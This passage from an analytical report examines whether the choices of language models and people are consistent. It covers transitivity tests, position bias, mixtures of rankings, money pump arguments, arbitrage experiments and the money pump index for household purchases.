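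If the experimenters listed the principles in a fixed sequence, we would expect a model that favors one position to show a near-complete reversal. A model that always picked the first act would have a perfect ranking that matched the sequence, and swapping the acts would reverse it. These five cases account for 10 of the 36 sets that fit one ranking, including Grok's only near-certain ranking, so position bias probably explains some of the 60%.

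### What averaging hides and what it repairs

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 choice sets, four of the five models appeared to have an orderly set of values. All four ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 individual sets did. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact.

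Averaging can create a fit to a mixture of rankings but never remove one. If every individual set fits a mixture, the average must fit too, because a mixture of mixtures is itself a mixture. The average can also fit when the individual sets do not, because opposite cycles cancel out. Averaging can either create or remove a fit to a single majority ranking, as in the example of people with three different rankings.

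Wasson and colleagues also write that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth severity block, in both orders. Still, an average over different situations cannot show that a model follows the same ranking in each.

Averaging over presentation orders is easier to defend. Suppose a model's scores for x, y and z are 0, 0.5 and 1.2, and whichever option comes first gets an extra 1. With logit noise at temperature 1, its choices are:

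| Choice | First-named option shown first | First-named option shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 62% | 18% | 40% |
| y over z | 57% | 15% | 36% |
| x over z | 45% | 10% | 27% |

The first column contains a majority cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x), but the model has a stable ranking of z, y, x, which the average recovers. Testing each order separately, as Wasson and colleagues did, can therefore make a position bias look like a violation of transitivity. The separate analyses by Chawla and colleagues have the same problem, but their main analysis avoids it by pooling both orders.

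Mazeika and colleagues interpret position effects as a way for models to express indifference when they have to choose. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked option A in both orders. With $10,000 it always took the money, and with $1,000 it always took the car. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities more accurate. These results show that position matters most when options are close in value. But a simple bonus for one position would produce the same pattern, so the results do not show that the model uses position to signal indifference.

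### Why the two studies differ on mixtures

Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicts choices better than one ranking does. Wasson and colleagues found that far fewer choice sets fit a mixture than fit one ranking. The findings probably differ mainly because the two groups asked different questions.

Chawla and colleagues compared the prediction errors of a mixture of rankings with those of a single ranking. Their fitted mixture always satisfies the condition that Wasson and colleagues tested, because logit noise and random picks are themselves mixtures of rankings. When choices violate that condition, the mixture cannot reproduce them exactly, but it may still predict them better than the single ranking.

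Wasson and colleagues, on the other hand, allowed error rates of up to 50% around a single ranking but no errors around a mixture of rankings. Suppose a model chooses x over y and y over z 99% of the time, and x over z 95% of the time. Its choices follow one ranking almost perfectly, but they fail the mixture test because the proportions for x over y, y over z and z over x add up to 2.03. At least three of the eight sets that met the 90% standard failed the mixture test. Exact probabilities reveal violations this small, which sampling error would hide in a human experiment. Wasson and colleagues do not report how small a violation their test ignores.

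Pooling answers across prompts also favors mixtures. Chawla and colleagues fitted their model to answers from all wordings and both orders together, without a term for wording or order. Some of their rankings may therefore reflect differences between prompts rather than changes between answers to the same prompt. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, and when they averaged across orders, mixtures fitted four of their five language models.

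The tasks also differed. A model that is uncertain about 50 isotopes may make different mistakes from one that compares seven moral violations, and even the two moral tasks covered different topics.

Reasoning may also matter. Several of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested reasoned before answering, and the reasoning sampled each time could favor a different ranking. Wasson and colleagues' models could not reason before answering. But reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B answer without it and still had an effective number of about two or three rankings in the self-driving car dilemmas. Running both analyses on the same questions, with reasoning on and off, would distinguish between these explanations.

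### Economic choices and reasoning models

Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments, again without reasoning. In each prompt, they gave the expected return and standard deviation of two portfolios and asked for a one-letter answer. They showed every pair in both orders and removed position effects before testing transitivity.

Every model favored a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse on both. When a model preferred a to b and b to c, it also preferred a to c in 86% to 100% of cases, compared with 50% for random answers. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 86%, was not above 95%. All twelve models were risk-averse, but their estimated risk aversion differed by a factor of almost four.

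The models' choices were much less stable when irrelevant details changed. When offered two identical portfolios, most models nearly always chose the same label. Buchanan and Foster note that this does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but a strong position bias could also decide choices between portfolios that are close in value.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. In the least stable model, Gemma 4 31B, the average score corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. With logit noise around fixed values, the odds should not change. Most of these models therefore ranked the options fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences varied.

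The strength of a preference also matters when a model states amounts of money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between the amounts for two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to exchanging them. Ford and colleagues measured how far the models' answers departed from the best-fitting consistent values and concluded that a single utility function cannot faithfully summarize those answers.

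Reasoning seems to make choices between lotteries more consistent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on four axioms of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Models of different families and sizes satisfied them more often when they reasoned before answering. Tak and colleagues also argue that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality. Buchanan and Foster found better results for such models, at least on transitivity, which they tested after removing position effects.

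The improvement may come from arithmetic. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff became higher. A model that calculates average payoffs correctly will satisfy all four axioms on such questions, but it cannot decide which joke is funnier or whom a car should sacrifice this way. On the self-driving car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B both reasoned before answering, but their choices still fell short of strong stochastic transitivity by about 8 and 9 percentage points, respectively, more than noise would explain.

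## Working out whether an inconsistency can be exploited

Some inconsistencies could cost the chooser money. The usual argument is the money pump, in which a trader sells a person a series of swaps. She likes each swap when she makes it, but together they leave her with what she started with and less cash. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Philosophers mostly use it to argue that rational preferences contain no cycles, but it also gives a practical measure of how much an inconsistency matters.

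### What a money pump requires

Suppose a person prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and would pay more than $1 for each swap to the option she prefers. She owns x. A trader offers her z for x and $1, then y for z and $1, then x for y and $1. If she accepts all three offers, she owns x again and has $3 less, and the trader can start over.

A money pump needs a preference cycle, which can have any length. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* defines a cycle as a sequence in which the agent strictly prefers each object to the one before it, and the first object to the last. The agent must also care enough about each swap to pay for it, which most choice experiments don't measure. Someone who picks z over x 20 times out of 20 might still refuse to pay a dime to swap x for z. The trader must also keep making offers, and the agent must judge each offer on its own.

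A person can avoid the pump by reasoning back from the last swap, which is called backward induction. She knows that if she ever owns y, she will pay to swap it for x. So when the trader offers her y for z, she is choosing between keeping z and ending up with x, and she refuses because she prefers z. She accepts only the first swap, paying $1 for z, which she prefers to x. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, notes that backward induction protects a cyclic chooser from the standard pump but not from a modified one.

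Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, present another pump that works despite foresight. In a pump of this kind, the trader announces three offers in advance to a person who owns x:

1. Pay $1 to keep x and end the trading.
2. Otherwise, swap x for y and end the trading.
3. Otherwise, swap x for z.

At the last offer she would take z, because she prefers it to x. At the second offer she would therefore take y, because she prefers it to z. At the first offer she is choosing between y and x minus $1, so she pays. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept x for free.

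She could still avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, whatever she prefers later. *Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends such arguments, replies that this escape runs into problems when spelled out in detail. The book also answers the objection that an infinite series of offers can exploit even people who follow expected utility, arguing that foresight protects them.

*On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) shows that behavior can be immune to money pumps even if it satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions. For example, the cyclic chooser could refuse to swap for any option she likes less than something she owned earlier. She would swap x for z but then refuse y, because she likes y less than x. Her choices would still form a perfect cycle in an experiment that presented each pair separately.

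### Why violations of independence are different

The common ratio effect does not by itself create a preference cycle that a trader could exploit. Suppose someone chooses a sure 16 over an 80% chance of 21, and a 20% chance of 21 over a 25% chance of 16. She could rank the four lotteries in the order listed, which is transitive. A trader can charge her for moving up this ranking, but she will not pay to move back down.

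To exploit her, the trader has to link the two choices:

1. She owns a ticket that pays 16 if she wins a draw with a one-in-four chance.
2. Before the draw, the trader offers to change the prize to an 80% chance of 21 for a small fee. This gives her a 20% chance of 21 overall, so she accepts.
3. If she wins the draw, the trader offers her a sure 16 instead of the 80% chance of 21, for another small fee. She accepts again.

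Her ticket now pays what it paid at the start, but she has lost the first fee, and also the second if she won the draw. The exploitation works only if she does not foresee the second swap and judges the remaining lottery afresh after the draw. If she foresaw the second swap, she would not pay for the first, and if she stuck to her plan, she would refuse the second. Her answers to two separate questions do not show which of these she would do.

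*Money pumping*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that they depart from the axioms of expected utility. Even if this is true, some departures may not expose them. Cubitt and Sugden had to add two conditions to their framework to derive a consistent ranking and the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence.

### What a trader could expect to earn

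Random errors can also cost a person money, because a trader can repeat a bad offer until the person accepts it by mistake. The following comparison of the trader's takings is original to this report.

Suppose her choices have logit noise of scale s, measured in dollars (s is 1/λ in the earlier notation). If a trader asks her to pay c for something worth nothing to her, the expected takings per offer are

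c / (1 + exp(c/s)).

A higher price earns more when she accepts, but she accepts less often. The best price is about 1.28s, which she pays 22% of the time, so the trader takes about 0.28s per offer. If she has a real cycle and values each swap at v, the takings are

c / (1 + exp((c − v)/s)).

With v = 2s, the best price is 2s, and she pays it half the time. The trader then takes 1s per offer.

| Value of each swap to her | Accepts it when free | Best price | Accepts at that price | Takings per offer |
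|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise only) | 50% | 1.28s | 22% | 0.28s |
| 0.5s | 62% | 1.40s | 29% | 0.40s |
| 1s | 73% | 1.57s | 36% | 0.57s |
| 2s | 88% | 2.00s | 50% | 1.00s |
| 4s | 98% | 3.21s | 69% | 2.21s |

If s is 50 cents, 100 offers would cost the person with noise alone about $14 and the person who values each swap at 2s about $50. Exploiting a weak cycle would not earn much more than exploiting noise.

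The trader can't get around the limit of 0.28s by selling the noisy chooser things she likes. If she ranks x above z, he can charge her more to swap z for x, but he has to get x back before he can sell it to her again, and she will want just as much to give it up. Around a full loop, her gains and losses in value cancel out, so the trader profits only from her errors.

A tremble model with a constant error rate gives absurd results when the stakes are high. Someone who errs 11.3% of the time, whatever is at stake, would accept about one in nine offers to pay $1,000 for nothing. A trader making these offers would earn $113 per offer on average, and could earn more by raising the price. The experiments with dominated lotteries showed that real people reject obviously bad options much more reliably than this.

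Changing preferences can also cost a person money, even if she makes no errors. The person who draws one of three transitive rankings before each choice may value her best option at $2, the middle one at $1 and the worst at nothing. In two of the three rankings, x is worth $1 more to her than y. The same is true of y over z, and of z over x. If a trader offers to swap her z for y, y for x and then x for z, charging just under $1 each time, she will accept two-thirds of the offers and pay an average of about 67 cents per offer for as long as she keeps trading.

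Whether this is exploitation depends on what happens between the trades. Suppose the professor in the earlier example, whose preferred meeting place changes with the day, pays a little to move each meeting. She gets a more convenient meeting each time. But if she pays for ten changes before a single meeting, she wastes most of the money.

### Deciding by majority

A person can protect herself from a trader by taking the majority of several answers, which removes most independent errors. The table shows how often three choosers who do this would choose x over y, y over z and z over x.

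| Chooser | One answer per pair | Majority of five | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking x, y, z with errors of 11.3% | 8.9% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| True cycle with errors of 11.3% | 70% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Three rankings, each a third of the time | 30% | 49% | 68% |

The person with three rankings becomes more cyclic with repetition, just as the person with a true cycle does. She picks x over y two-thirds of the time, and the majority of her repeated answers favors x 79% of the time. The same is true of the other two pairs. Repetition can average away noise around one ranking, but not a true cycle or a balanced mixture of rankings like this one.

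If the noisy chooser decides on each offer by a majority of five independent answers, the most a trader can take from her falls from 0.28s to about 0.15s per offer. If the cyclic chooser who values each swap at 2s does the same, the most a trader can take from her rises slightly, from 1s to 1.09s per offer, because she more reliably accepts offers that look good to her.

Majority voting reduces errors slowly when two options are close. Taking the majority of five answers lowers a 40% error rate only to 32%. With Fechnerian noise, however, these errors also lose the least value, because the options differ little. Repetition does not correct systematic errors, such as a consistent misreading or a language model's position bias.

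### Experiments that traded against people

Experimenters have run real money pumps against people whose choices conflicted with their prices. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, used pairs of bets like those of Lichtenstein and Slovic. Braga (2003) reports in *Preference Reversal* that people chose one bet from each of six pairs, priced all twelve bets, and then repeated the task. In one group, the experimenters traded once after each run on every pair where a person's choice conflicted with their prices.

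For example, someone might choose the safer bet but price it at $3 and the riskier bet at $5. The experimenters would sell her the riskier bet for $5, exchange it for the safer bet, and buy that one back for $3. She would own neither bet and would have lost $2 of the $7 she started with. The experimenters had told participants only that they might make any trade that fitted the participants' answers.

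| Group | Reversals per person: first run / second run | Average price difference in a reversal: first run / second run |
|---|---|---|
| No trading | 1.89 / 1.68 | $4.79 / $3.41 |
| Trading | 2.42 / 1.60 | $3.27 / $1.77 |

Multiplying the averages roughly estimates the money at risk per person, which fell from about $7.90 to $2.80 in the group that faced trading and from about $9.10 to $5.70 in the other group. Losing money therefore seems to have made people more consistent, but practice probably accounts for part of the change. After the first round of losses, people still reversed in more than a quarter of the pairs.

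Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made the money pump more obvious. According to Braga, each of 83 people saw one pair of bets at a time, said which bet they preferred and stated a "fair" price for each. If the answers conflicted, the experimenters traded with them immediately and asked about the same pair again until the answers agreed. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Sixteen people reversed on the second pair and 7 on the third. Those 7 included 1 of the 40 people who had lost money earlier and 6 of the 43 who had not.

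The lesson lasted for the rest of the session, but it may have had little to do with preferences. Braga points out that participants in this experiment had no chance of playing the bets, so their only incentive was to avoid losses. Any consistent set of answers would achieve that, whether or not it matched what they wanted.

Later experiments also suggest that people learn to avoid a particular trap. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews two of them. Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found that the learning carried over to hypothetical questions about lotteries with outcomes such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly because people lowered their prices for the riskier bet. Cherry and Shogren later got similar results by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples, without taking any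 money.

Loomes and colleagues argue that people rarely meet such transparent pumps outside confidence tricks, and that simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers probably protect people from those tricks better than consistent preferences would. In their own experiment, which used repeated markets without a money pump, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not become rarer. Reversals did become rarer in the market experiment by James Cox and David Grether, but people there had moved their asking prices toward previous market prices, which could reduce reversals without making anyone's preferences more consistent.

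Participants in these pumps had to stand by their earlier answers, so the experimenters, unlike ordinary traders, could look through the answers and trade only where they conflicted. Even purely random reversals therefore cost participants money. If the transitive chooser with an error rate of 11.3% had to honor her answers in the same way, an experimenter could profit from all of the 10% of triples in which she shows a cycle. Two of the three experimenters who ran the 1985 pump later argued, in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013), that stable preferences with random errors can explain reversals when people actually play the bets.

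### The money pump index

Economists also use the money pump to measure inconsistency in ordinary shopping, without trading against anyone. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) starts from the generalized axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes it at least as much. Under the axiom, if a chain of such choices reveals that she likes basket A at least as much as basket B, then A must not have been strictly cheaper than B when she bought B.

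Suppose coffee costs $6 and nuts cost $4 in January, and the prices are the other way round in February. A shopper buys 6 coffees and 4 bags of nuts in January, and 4 coffees and 6 bags of nuts in February. She spends $52 each month, although the other month's basket would have cost only $48. An imaginary trader who bought each basket at the lower price and sold it to her at the higher one would make $8. In general, if she buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, the money pump index is

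[p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′),

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. In the example it is 8/104, or 7.7%. Echenique and colleagues call the trader a fictional character, because they use the pump only as a unit of measurement.

They applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 American households, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 violated the axiom at least once. Averaged over violations only, the index was about 6% of food spending, or roughly $12.80 a month. A household violated the axiom in about 3 of 325 possible pairs of periods, so the typical loss over all pairs would be far smaller.

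The index covers only short cycles, because 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show, in a comment with the same title as the original article, that computing the mean or median index is impractical for large datasets.

A researcher cannot tell from a positive index alone whether noise or a stable pattern caused it. The shopper in the example might have used a coupon that the data leave out, picked up the wrong bag, had guests who like nuts, or followed a stable habit that violates the axiom. She faced each set of prices only once, so her switching rate cannot be calculated. Echenique and colleagues show that changing tastes raise the index. They looked for seasonal changes in taste by comparing ice cream with all other food, but found a slightly lower index between summer and winter (1.52%) than between winter and spring (2.16%).

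Echenique and colleagues also tested whether errors in the recorded prices could explain the violations. When they set the size of the error to the spread of coupon discounts, about 1.1 cents per unit, they could not reject rational behavior for any violation. Only when they cut the assumed error to a fifth of that did the test reject it for about 5% of violations. But the test rejects too rarely by design, so it does not show that the households were rational. A count of violations does not measure randomness either. When they simulated households that divided their spending at random, only 3 or 4 out of 494 violated the axiom, far fewer than the real households. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) defends the amount a trader could extract as a useful measure of how far a consumer departs from maximizing utility, but a large departure can still have any of these causes.

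### Do consistency scores carry over?

If consistency were a general ability, people who scored well in an experiment should also be hard to exploit elsewhere. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency*, tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The customers divided tokens between two accounts 22 times, with each account equally likely to be the one that paid out. Chen and colleagues compared these choices with the same people's purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months. Their main score is the largest share of the budget that a consistent shopper could have been using efficiently, so a score of 1 means no violations. They also calculated the money pump index and two other measures.

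The average scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but a person's score in one did not predict her score in the other. The same was true of all four measures.

The experiment and the supermarket also differed greatly in how random people's choices were, even though the averages were similar. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares across rounds or months and checked whether their real choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. At the 5% level, 77% of people passed in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket. Those who passed in the experiment were no more likely to pass in the supermarket.

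Scores agreed better within the laboratory than within the supermarket. In three laboratory tasks, another 302 people divided money between two accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. Correlations between scores on these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Correlations between supermarket scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 across types of food and from 0.11 to 0.19 across pairs of years.

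These low correlations make the lack of a link between the two settings harder to interpret. A supermarket score that barely predicts the same person's score in other years cannot correlate strongly with anything else. If the correlations within each setting are a guide to reliability, the two scores would correlate at only about 0.2 even if they reflected the same ability. A sample of 1,055 should be large enough to detect that, so the results count against one general ability but not against a weaker connection.

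Chen and colleagues suggest that measurement is part of the problem, because they had to reconstruct supermarket budgets from what people bought. The supermarket scores agreed better with each other when the researchers made stronger assumptions about preferences. Consistency also seemed to depend on different things in each setting. People became more consistent in the second half of the experiment, while frequent shoppers were more consistent in the supermarket. A laboratory score is therefore a poor guide to how much a trader could take from the same person in a shop.
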